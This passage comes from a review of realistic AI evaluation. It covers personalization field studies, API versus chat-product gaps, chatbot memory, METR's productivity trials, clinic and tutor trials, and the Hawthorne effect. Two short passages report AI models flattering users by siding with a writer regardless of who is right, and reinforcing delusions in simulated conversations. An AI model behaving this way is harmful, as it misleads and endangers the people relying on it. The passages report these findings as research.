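Some of the personalization may not have existed before the study. People who had switched memory off had to switch it on, and others may have written custom instructions during the study. After the invitation, 251 of the 400 ChatGPT users said they had told it their name. The published figures don't separate those who had done so before the study from those who did it that day.

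The study might also understate the effect on regular users. The survey screened people by asking whether they had ever interacted with the chatbot, so it could admit someone who had tried it once. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues also report that only 238 of the 400 ChatGPT users had any stored memories, so the memory feature had nothing to recall for the other 162.

Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 800 finished it. Some of the others were reluctant to create or log in to an account, and some lost patience with a slow chatbot. The people who finished were therefore probably more comfortable with chatbot accounts than those who left.

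The researchers also checked whether participants had followed the instructions. ChatGPT users had to supply public links to three of their chats, and the researchers examined a random sample of 50 links. Fifteen didn't work and three led to a different question. Of the other 32 links, 27 contained a correct response to the intended question, four contained earlier conversation, and one had the wrong content.

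Wang and colleagues consider this a high rate of compliance among the links they could check, and add that their main conclusions don't depend on each question being asked separately. But if someone asks about a haircut and then about a film in the same chat, the first exchange may influence the second answer. The analysis would count that influence as variety between users, although it doesn't come from what the chatbot had stored. There were four such cases in 32, so this influence is unlikely to explain the whole drop for Tesla.

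### Is it personalization or the product?

The field and offline answers came from different systems. Besides stored memories, a chat product may add hidden instructions, an approximate location, web search and filters. It could therefore answer differently from the API even on a new account with no memories.

Location clearly affected the answers. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues excluded answers that named only chain restaurants and asked users whether the restaurants in the remaining answers were near them. Users described the restaurants as local in 59% of these answers from ChatGPT and 81% of those from Gemini. Using a user's location is personalization in a broad sense, but it doesn't require any history, and adding memories to an API call would not reproduce it.

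A better control would have each participant ask the questions in three ways:

1. From their own account, with memory, past chats and custom instructions on
2. From the same account, with all of these off
3. From a new, empty account on the same device

Participants would ask each question several times in random order, and the researchers would send the same question through the API at about the same time. The difference between the first two conditions would measure the effect of stored personal data. The second and third conditions would differ only if the account used information that the user can't switch off. Any difference between the empty account and the API would come from the product, including its use of location. If recommendations from empty accounts varied as much as those from people's own accounts, memory would explain little of the Tesla result.

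The survey data could also provide a rough first check by comparing ChatGPT users who had no stored memories with those who had some. Wang, Ho and Koyejo's paper doesn't report that comparison.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, have since compared the API with nearly empty accounts. Jennifer Wang led this study, and Ho and Koyejo worked on both studies. The team created new accounts for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, turned off memory and chat history, and opened a fresh browser for each trial. They disabled web search and other tools where they could, and told Gemini not to search. Their software sent the same benchmark questions to the chat product and the API within seconds of each other.

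Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat products. The size and direction of the gap varied a good deal. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the chat product. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better in the chat product.

One of the largest gaps was in flattery. The test pairs a post about a quarrel with a version rewritten so that the other side is in the right. It counts how often a model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the chat product.

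The researchers tried to make the API behave like the product by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the product's but hardly changed the accuracy gap. Adjusting the temperature and similar settings didn't close the gap either. Some of it may come from differences in model version, because the researchers can't confirm that the product and the API used exactly the same version of each model.

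Personalization can't explain these differences, because the accounts had almost nothing to personalize with. Part of the gap in the 2025 study may therefore also have come from the product. The size of that part is unknown, because the 2026 study tested newer models with exam questions, not requests for recommendations. Repeated answers agreed slightly less often in the chat products than through the API (94.8% against 96.9%), but exam questions leave much less room for variety than a request for five companies.

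The date of a test can also matter. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to someone with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A language model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half in ChatGPT's temporary chats, to keep one conversation from affecting the next. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat product, but with GPT-5 the chat product was somewhat worse.

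Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Researchers who collect field answers one month and offline answers the next could mistake such a change for personalization.

### What sock puppets get wrong

Wang, Ho and Koyejo recommend adding sock puppets to benchmark evaluations, and consider them closer to real use than ordinary offline tests. In their study, the Profile method tended to produce the most varied recommendations, more varied even than those in users' accounts. They see this as promising if testers can match the spread of answers real users receive.

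That condition is demanding, because two sets of recommendations can have the same entropy without sharing a single option. If half of a group gets films A to E and the other half gets F to J, replacing all ten titles with ten others leaves the entropy unchanged. Sock puppets could therefore reproduce how much the answers vary without matching which users get which answers.

*Personalization Double Binds*, a later version of the companion paper by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, shows how inaccurate simulated users can be. It tests a method from earlier research in which the prompt states the user's identity, for example "Keep in mind that I am Black." With this method, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and 6% of the simulated White users. Among the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of them Black, one person received that recommendation.

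The answers from real accounts showed few statistically significant differences by race or gender, although both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women. A company that relied on the identity prompts might conclude that its chatbot stereotypes people heavily, and make its answers more uniform to correct a problem users seldom encounter.

The method probably fails because it makes the user's race the most noticeable thing in the prompt. An ordinary account may include the facts that the user is planning a trip, has a sore knee and prefers short answers, with no indication of which the chatbot should use.

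### Four months with a diary chatbot

A chatbot may have the right information about its user and still not use it well. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) studied this with Luke, a diary chatbot running on GPT-4.1-mini. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 40 people talked to Luke in 1,872 sessions, writing about whatever they liked and rating each session from 1 to 7.

In each session, the software randomly gave Luke one of seven kinds of memory. The most basic was a summary of earlier conversations. Three others added to this summary the most important 10%, 50% or 100% of the user's earlier turns. The remaining three added ten relevant passages retrieved from the same 10%, 50% or 100%.

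On existing benchmarks, which ask direct questions about past conversations, accuracy ranged from 19.7% with only a summary to 70.1% with everything. Users' satisfaction hardly changed, and no version differed from the summary-only version by more than 0.06 standard deviations of one person's ratings.

To find out why, Sumida and colleagues collected 72 moments when a user brought up something from an earlier session or tested Luke's memory. One user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended. With every earlier message available, the model replied that this "sounds like a perfect way to unwind" but didn't mention any specific music. When the researchers asked it directly, it named Bruno Mars and four Japanese musicians.

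Across all 72 moments, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions correctly but mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts in its natural replies. The second figure understates the model's performance, because a good reply needn't list all five musicians. Under a looser standard, which required only that the reply show some memory of the subject, the model succeeded 22.2% of the time. Newer models did better. Given only a summary, GPT-5.5 met this standard in 53.4% of cases, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4.1-mini.

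Users were 0.56 standard deviations more satisfied with sessions in which Luke picked up on such a reference. This comes from just 48 sessions with 16 people, and the researchers did not control when Luke succeeded, so something else may have made those sessions better. Ratings were lower when Luke brought up a memory at the wrong moment, but this happened only eight times.

Every version of Luke had a summary, so the study tested only the effect of adding more memory and doesn't show that memory is useless. Detectable references to memory occurred in only about 3.5% of sessions, which gave the extra memory few chances to affect the average rating.

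Participants wrote about their own lives over several months, which is closer to authentic use than pasting in 13 questions. But they were paid and had to spend at least an hour a month with Luke and write roughly 2,000 words in English. Thirty-seven of the 40 were women, and the satisfaction results come from 29 people, mainly because the researchers excluded nine who gave nearly the same rating every time.

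*MemUse* suggests that testers who adopt Wang, Ho and Koyejo's proposal need to do more than switch memory on. Exam questions can show whether memory interferes with a correct answer, but they don't give the model an occasion to use what it knows about the user. Testing whether it uses that knowledge requires remarks like the one about the music, where the user expects the chatbot to remember without being asked.

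### What ChatGPT stores about people

Better sock puppets would need data resembling what a chatbot stores about real users. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained such data for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* without OpenAI's cooperation. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users requested theirs and donated their conversations to research. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them.

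Only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some, but ChatGPT evidently created most of the memories unprompted. Many users may not realise this. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues report that 68% of the ChatGPT users in the study of 800 accounts didn't know the memory feature existed.

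About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, most often a wish or a goal, such as one user's wish to work on self-regulation. These memories differ from the raw transcripts in the History method, and they are more about what people want than the Profile method's sentences about glasses and grandchildren. A set of realistic sock puppets would also include some with no memories.

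Stored memories can be wrong too. Using word matching, Dash and colleagues report that 84% were directly grounded in what users had written. When GPT-4o judged the meaning instead, it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. After one person asked for bands like Nirvana, the assistant stored the memory "User likes Nirvana." That inference is harmless, but a mistaken one about someone's health could affect later medical answers. A test that used accurate profiles would miss such errors.

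### The request for user profiles

Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask AI companies to give researchers a set of anonymized or synthetic user profiles that as a whole resembles the company's real users. For example, the set should have the right proportion of people with empty memories and the right mix of interests, even if no profile describes a real person. They also ask for information about how personalization works, since a profile is of limited use to a tester who doesn't know which parts of it reach the model.

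Researchers can collect some profiles themselves, but volunteers may differ from other users. In the study of 800 accounts, 78 of the 238 people with stored memories shared them with the researchers. An extra payment of $0.40 raised the share who agreed from 21% to 44%. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues didn't publish these memories, which included detailed health histories, illegal drug use and information about users' friends and children.

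A company that released anonymized profiles would face the same problem. Removing names may not be enough if a profile still mentions a rare illness, an unusual job and two children. Synthetic profiles are safer, but outsiders would need a way to check that they resemble real ones. The answers from the 800 accounts offer a partial check. If the synthetic profiles were realistic, loading them into the same version of the product should produce similar recommendations in similar proportions. However, the comparison would have to use the spring 2025 version, and ChatGPT can now draw on a user's full conversation history as well as saved memories.

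Profiles also wouldn't remove the differences between the product and the API. Researchers who can only paste a profile into an API call are still using a sock puppet, though a more detailed one. Wang, Baumann and colleagues therefore want outside testers to be able to examine the layers between the model and the reply, including search, personalization and filtering. A company could start by offering test accounts in its ordinary chat product, which researchers could load with a synthetic profile and reset after each question.

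## Trials in ordinary work, care and teaching

With such test accounts, researchers could see what a chatbot tells a person with a given profile, but not whether using it left the person better off. To find that out, they have to study work, treatment or schooling that would go ahead anyway, and compare the results with and without the system. In FRAME's sandbox, by contrast, the panel's handling of a case has no real consequences.

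### How seldom researchers measure outcomes

In *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, Reiter (2025) uses "impact evaluation" to mean deploying a system and measuring changes in "key performance indicators", the results that an organisation or its users care about, such as sales or the time doctors spend on paperwork.

Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, once ran such a study himself. His team built a program to write letters advising people to stop smoking, based on each smoker's answers to a questionnaire. They randomly assigned 2,553 smokers to receive a tailored letter, a standard letter or a note thanking them for taking part. Six months later they asked who had stopped, and tested saliva for nicotine residues to check the answers. The tailored letters were not effective, which the team could not have learned by asking raters which letter they preferred. Quit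 rates were highest among people who got the standard letter, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Companies more often run A/B tests, which randomly show visitors one of two versions of a web page. In one of Reiter's examples, 88,106 visitors to a shopping site saw customer reviews translated by either a general system or a customised one. The customised system raised the share of visitors who bought something by 8.7%. Other studies have no comparison group. One tool alerted credit officers to news about companies that had borrowed money, and 23% of its 3,500 alerts contained new information. That suggests the tool was useful, but doesn't show that the officers made better decisions.

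Reiter searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing that held 105,850 papers in March 2025, for studies that measured impact. He found 45, or 0.04%. His keywords would have missed four of ten examples he already knew about, so he estimates the true share at around 0.1%. Only 14 of the 45 papers gave the impact study at least half a page and a table or figure.

Many papers in the archive are theoretical, and Reiter doesn't think those need an impact evaluation. He also left out medical journals, where such trials are more common. The count therefore reflects what language researchers choose to study, not everything known about the effects of language technology. He attributes the shortage to researchers' training and incentives, and to the difficulty of finding a partner willing to deploy a system. Companies have less trouble with this, and 71% of the papers appeared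 in conference tracks for industry. Reiter hopes that impact evaluations will be much more common by 2036, although he expects most researchers to keep using cheaper methods.

Reiter also argues that impact evaluation avoids Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target) because researchers directly measure the outcome they care about. But many performance indicators are only stand-ins for that outcome, and the measured gain can depend heavily on which one a company chooses. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer and colleagues in which AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%. The same developers started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases than developers without AI, but app downloads did not rise to match.

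### Twenty-eight cases and a four-stage framework

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collect 28 cases in which a system did well on a standard measure but, in their view, failed to help the people who used it or were affected by it. They trace the failures to three causes.

In "proxy displacement", developers treat something easy to measure as though it were the real goal. For example, one widely used algorithm predicted patients' healthcare costs, and hospitals used the resulting score to judge who needed extra care. Because spending is a poor guide to need, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score.

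"Temporal collapse" means mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. For example, trials of mental-health chatbots have found fewer symptoms after two or three weeks, but evidence of a meaningful benefit at longer follow-up is weak and mixed. "Distributional concealment" means that an average hides people who do badly. Personalized learning systems, for instance, can raise a class's average while the weakest students gain much less than the strongest.

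Mondal and Bhardwaj looked for cases where a system scored well but did not produce a useful result, so their collection shows that these failures occur, but not how often. Several of the systems, including the cost algorithm, are not generative AI. Other cases are predictions rather than observed failures. For instance, the one on AI-written study notes relies on older research showing that people remember more when they have to recall material themselves.

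Their proposed remedy has four stages, which they illustrate with an imaginary company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant:

1. List the people affected and what each group wants. Besides senior and junior engineers, this includes security staff, managers and the customers who use the software.
2. Decide what improvement would mean for each group and how to measure it. For junior engineers, it might include learning to program without help.
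3. Write down how the assistant could help or harm each group over time. Junior engineers might finish more work but lose practice in finding their own mistakes.
4. Compare people working alone, the AI alone, and the two together, then follow each group over time and report its results separately.

Mondal and Bhardwaj use invented numbers in the example to show what a report might look like. The assistant benefits senior engineers (+0.4) and harms junior engineers (−0.3) and security review (−0.5), although the seller's figures show faster work overall.

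They define the benefit, which they call utility, as a change in what a person can do:

U = C_after − C_before

C stands for a set of measures, such as the quality of someone's decisions and how much they remember. The "before" value can be the person's ability before they had the system, or the ability they would have had at the later date without it. If a pupil scores 50 in September and 60 in December, the tutor's effect under the first definition is ten points, even though the pupil might have gained eight of them from ordinary lessons. The fourth stage provides for a comparison group, which removes this problem.

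Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that long studies are expensive and suggest using simulated users to forecast slow changes, such as a loss of skill, after checking the simulations against data from real deployments. This looks like the weakest part of the plan for now, because a simulation that imitates a conversation badly is unlikely to predict what a year of such conversations does to someone. They respond more convincingly to the objection that better benchmarks would be enough. Harder test questions can't turn a prediction of cost into a measure of need, and a test taken once can't show whether someone's skills are declining.

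### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medical researchers distinguish between efficacy and effectiveness. Efficacy is whether a treatment can work under favourable conditions, with carefully chosen patients and staff who make sure everyone takes the right dose. Effectiveness is whether it works in ordinary practice, where patients forget their pills and doctors are in a hurry. Researchers can assign people at random in either kind of study, so readers can't tell from the word "randomized" which of the two a trial measures.

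Reiter contrasts two studies, both led by Moramarco, of software that summarises medical consultations. In the first, clinicians listened to mock consultations with an actor playing the patient, and researchers timed them correcting the software's summaries. The second followed 20 clinicians for seven months as they corrected summaries of consultations with their own patients. Correcting the summaries was 9% faster than writing them, and the corrected versions had slightly fewer mistakes than those the clinicians wrote themselves. Reiter comments that a saving this small may not justify the cost of the tool.

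A study of effectiveness also has to count people who don't use the system. Suppose a school offers 100 pupils an AI tutor. Forty use it and gain ten marks each, while 60 never open it and gain nothing. The average gain from offering the tutor is four marks, which is the figure the school needs to decide whether to buy it. Leaving out the 60 would raise the average to ten marks but make the comparison unreliable, because pupils who choose to use a tutor may have improved anyway.

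Benchmarks come closer to measuring efficacy, but they capture only part of it. The health study with set scenarios found that a model can identify a condition and still not help the person using it.

### A randomized trial on developers' own projects

Programming has the most evidence of any occupation, and the best-known trial was run by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial as a response to two weaknesses in earlier work.

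Some earlier studies gave developers artificial tasks. In one, developers using AI wrote a very basic web server 56% faster, but that task probably resembles many examples in a model's training data. Other studies observed real work and found that developers using AI submitted 14% to 51% more code or changes. But AI can raise those numbers without making anyone more productive, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

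METR therefore fixed the tasks in advance and let developers choose them. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The trial worked as follows:

1. Each developer listed work that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They split anything that would take more than about two hours.
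2. For every task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. The equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on that task.
4. They did the work, usually while recording their screens, and submitted it for the project's normal review.
5. They reported how long it had taken, including any changes the reviewer asked for.

Developers who were allowed AI could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid developers $150 an hour. The trial measured the effectiveness of making AI available. Because the tasks were fixed beforehand, developers couldn't appear faster by choosing easier work once they knew they had AI.

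Becker and colleagues calculated the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

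The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, and reached no clear conclusion on the other ten. They warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of programming or for later models.

That warning was justified, and the 19% figure now describes only early-2025 tools. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured times remains more relevant. Even people who had just done the work were wrong about whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down, so a company can't safely rely on its staff's impressions of how much time a tool saves.

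### How reluctance to work without AI biased the follow-up

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and they completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the possibility that AI made no difference can't be ruled out from these figures alone.

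METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some refused to join a study that would take AI away for half of their tasks, and these were the developers who expected the most from it. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

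Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Eight take two hours each without AI, and AI saves 10% of that time. The other two take 20 hours each without AI and two hours with it. Over all ten jobs, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight short jobs, the trial measures a saving of 10%. Using a coin flip to assign the submitted jobs to AI or no AI can't correct this, because the two long jobs never enter the trial.

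Some of the bias arose after the coin flip. Developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If they tended to abandon the longest tasks, working without AI would look quicker than it was. Task times were also harder to measure than before, because some developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, which makes it unclear how many minutes to count for each.

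METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining or submitting tasks. The changes it has considered include paying more and making the trial shorter and more intensive. It could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part, and METR would need a larger group to detect the same effect.

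### Estimates that don't take AI away

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. One used records of 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, a coding agent (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long each job would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit and believes the true productivity gain was much lower.

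One possible reason is that people do different work when they have AI. METR (2026) explains this most clearly, in a survey that asked 349 technical workers how AI affected both their speed and the value of their work. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of two days. The speed-up is real, but without AI the researcher might never have built the display, because it wasn't important to the project.

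Survey respondents' median estimate was that they worked three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of added value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

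The newest experiment, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published on 30 November 2026), randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

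| Evidence | What METR compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, February to June 2025 | AI allowed or not, on developers' own tasks | 19% more time with AI |
| Second trial, returning developers | AI allowed or not, on developers' own tasks | 18% less time with AI |
| Second trial, new developers | AI allowed or not, on developers' own tasks | 4% less time with AI |
| Session records, January 2026 | Time spent, against a model's estimate of unaided time | 1.5 to 13 times faster |
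| Survey, February to April 2026 | Workers' estimates of their own speed | 3 times faster (median) |
| Pilot, November 2026 | A newer model against an older one, on one set task | 1.8 times faster with the newer model |

The units make the differences look larger than they are, because taking 18% less time is the same as working about 1.2 times as fast. The results still disagree considerably, though the second trial probably understates the benefit and the session records probably overstate it. The November pilot can't narrow the range, because nobody in it worked without AI.

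The pilot avoids the main problem of the second trial because participants get a capable model whichever group they are randomly assigned to. But METR now chooses the task, so the pilot loses what made the first trial unusual. Because developers have come to depend on AI in their ordinary work, its effect on that work has become harder to measure.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports how Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult. This tool uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them about possible errors. Clinicians can ignore the warnings.

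The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. It compared visits to clinicians who had AI Consult with visits to clinicians who didn't, and independent physicians rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if 100 of every 1,000 visits had a diagnostic error without the tool, 84 would have one with it. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups.

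The physicians judged written records. A tool that comments on notes may lead clinicians to write fuller ones, which can make the same treatment look better justified. Some of the reduction in errors could therefore come from better notes. These would still help the next clinician who sees the patient, but they wouldn't make this patient recover sooner.

Getting clinicians to use the tool took considerable effort. Penda had built reminders for common conditions into its electronic records, but fixed rules couldn't cover the variety of problems its staff saw. It then tried an early assistant based on a language model and noticed some improvements in care. It wanted AI Consult to show warnings at important decisions, but not so often that staff stopped reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Its managers also encouraged clinicians to act on the warnings, and the study presents this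 encouragement as necessary for the results.

The 16% and 13% figures therefore reflect both the tool and a campaign to promote it. A clinic that only installed the software might see a smaller effect. The campaign makes the study closer to a test of efficacy than its ordinary patients and busy clinics suggest.

A later randomized trial covered nearly 10,000 patient visits at 16 Penda clinics and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in the summer, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026), which seems to describe the same trial, reports that the clinics used a separate version, AI Consult 2.0. The trial found no significant change in treatment failure within 14 days.

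NPR also describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until the tool flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an unusual sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. Njeri said she would have missed it without the tool.

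This story and the trial's result are compatible. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have minor illnesses and recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does, so even a tool that prevented serious mistakes might hardly change the average outcome. The boy's cold would probably have cleared up, and his visit might have counted as a success even if nobody had found the defect. But one case can't show that the tool benefits patients overall, since warnings can also lead to unnecessary tests and referrals. A trial designed to detect rare, serious errors would need many more visits or a longer follow-up.

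These trials tested help for clinicians. Patients who consult a chatbot themselves are harder to study, because no professional checks the answer before they act on it. Reiter cites a 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues as an example of research with real patients asking about their own health. It was a feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic system in a primary care clinic. Such studies mainly establish whether a system can operate in a clinic, and a larger trial is needed to show whether patients do better.

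### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026, and they point in different directions.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) found that pupils improved in maths when teachers led them in using a tutor based on Google's Gemini models. Over eight weeks, their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which the company equates to more than a year of typical progress. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

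In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor added. Students seldom used the tutor, and they made small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without it.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

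The low use is the most informative result of the Tennessee trial. An offline test of a tutor begins with a student's question, so it can't detect that a student never asks one. Even ChatBench, in which people worked with a chatbot directly, required them to send at least one message per question. A developer with only such tests might respond to the Tennessee result by improving the tutor's explanations, even though students weren't reading the existing ones. The trial can't show how well the tutor teaches students who do use it. Schools would first have to find out why students ignored it, and the reason may be the timetable, the teacher or the page design.

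Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, so pupils' use of the tutor depended much less on their own initiative. The trials also differed in country, age group, subject and software, and any of these could account for the results, so they don't establish that tutors work when teachers organise their use. A better test would give the same tutor to similar schools and randomly assign some to use it in teacher-led lessons and others to leave its use to the students.

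The university result is the hardest to explain. Students may have let the tutor do work they needed to practise, or trusted its answers too much. The difference in grades can't distinguish between these explanations, though records of what students asked the tutor might. The trial does show that giving students a tutor can lower their grades, which no score for the quality of its answers would have predicted.

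In Sierra Leone, the stronger pupils gained most, so a school that wants to help pupils who have fallen behind would need separate results for each group. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this pattern distributional concealment. They also want companies to report whether students can still do the work without AI after weeks or months. An eight-week trial can show that pupils learned something during the programme, but a later test would be needed to show whether they retained it.

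### Consent, observation, chosen sites and outdated models

All these trials depend on people agreeing to take part. METR's researchers know roughly how this affected their result, because developers told them why they didn't take part. Most studies have no such explanations. In schools and clinics, the institution usually has to agree first, and institutions that volunteer to test a new tool are likely to be more interested in it and better equipped than those that don't.

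Observation can also change behaviour. METR's developers usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long each task took. When they used AI, they often chose to work in Cursor, which only 44% had used before and which was not the normal editor for some. They said that none of this had disturbed them much. If being recorded makes people work more steadily, it should do so with and without AI, so it would distort the comparison less than the times themselves. Providing a free subscription to a tool and a training session could affect the comparison more, because people may then use the tool more than they would have by choice.

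A/B tests largely avoid this problem, because nobody asks website visitors to take part, so they rarely notice that they are in a test. Testing without asking may be acceptable for the translation of a customer review, but a clinic can't test advice about a sick child that way, so medical trials will probably always involve more observation than everyday care does.

Each trial's setting limits how far its results apply. Penda had years of experience with digital records and earlier decision aids, which other clinics may lack. Becker and colleagues studied experts on large projects with strict standards, and a beginner starting a small program might have gained much more from the same tools. Some trials come from companies with an interest in the outcome. Google tested a tutor based on its own model, and OpenAI worked with Penda on the 2025 study. Reiter lists commercial incentives among the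 unsolved problems of evaluation. Repeat trials by outside researchers would help address this problem.

Finally, models change faster than researchers can report trials of them. Reiter's smoking study needed six months of follow-up for a single outcome, and a software company may replace its model more than once in that time. At Penda, the tool changed between the two studies, so nobody can tell how much the stricter design and the new version each contributed to the less encouraging result.

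One way to deal with model updates is to test the service instead of the model. Researchers could give half of a group of schools access to an AI tutor for a year and let the company update it as usual. They wouldn't learn which version worked best, but they would be testing what schools actually buy, since a subscription includes the updates. Another way is to follow METR's pilot and compare each new model with the last one on the same task, which is quick enough to repeat. However, the gains add up only for that task, and someone would still have to do it without AI at least once to provide a baseline.

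## How close the tests come to authentic use

Trials in clinics, classrooms and software projects are the most realistic tests so far, but even they leave out part of authentic use. The table rates the main tests against the seven questions to ask of a test. The ratings are rough judgements based on the published designs. "Real stakes" means the system's answers affect something the person cares about. The last column is about people rather than models. A dash means the question doesn't apply.

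| Test | Likely users | Own purpose | Own words | Actual product | Lasting use | Real stakes | Unaware of test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | No | No | No | No | No | No | – |
| Journalists' notebooks | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | – |
| VizWiz | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| WildBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| OpenAI's replays | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
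| Chatbot Arena | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Health study, ChatBench | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| ARIA field test | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| 800 users' accounts | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Luke, the diary chatbot | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| METR's 2025 trial | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
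| AI Consult in Nairobi | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shopping site's A/B test | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests reproduce people's own words more often than any other feature of authentic use, because a tester can copy them from a log or let participants type. Lasting use and real stakes are much rarer, and appear mainly where researchers studied work that people were doing anyway.

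Testers can record what happens before a model answers and reuse it with any later model. What happens afterwards depends on the answer, so testers need a live person to observe it, and that person usually has to agree to take part. That is why the people whose requests were reused in VizWiz and OpenAI's replays didn't know about the test and weren't affected by the new model's answers, while METR's developers had real work at stake and knew that researchers were timing it.

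Only the shopping site's A/B test combines real stakes with people who are unaware of the test. But its visitors read customer reviews that the system had translated and didn't have a conversation with it.

### Why a gap remains even in the field

People may behave differently because they know someone is studying them. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after studies at a telephone factory near Chicago between 1924 and 1933. In *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (2014), McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne found 19 studies designed to measure it, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve reported a statistically significant effect.

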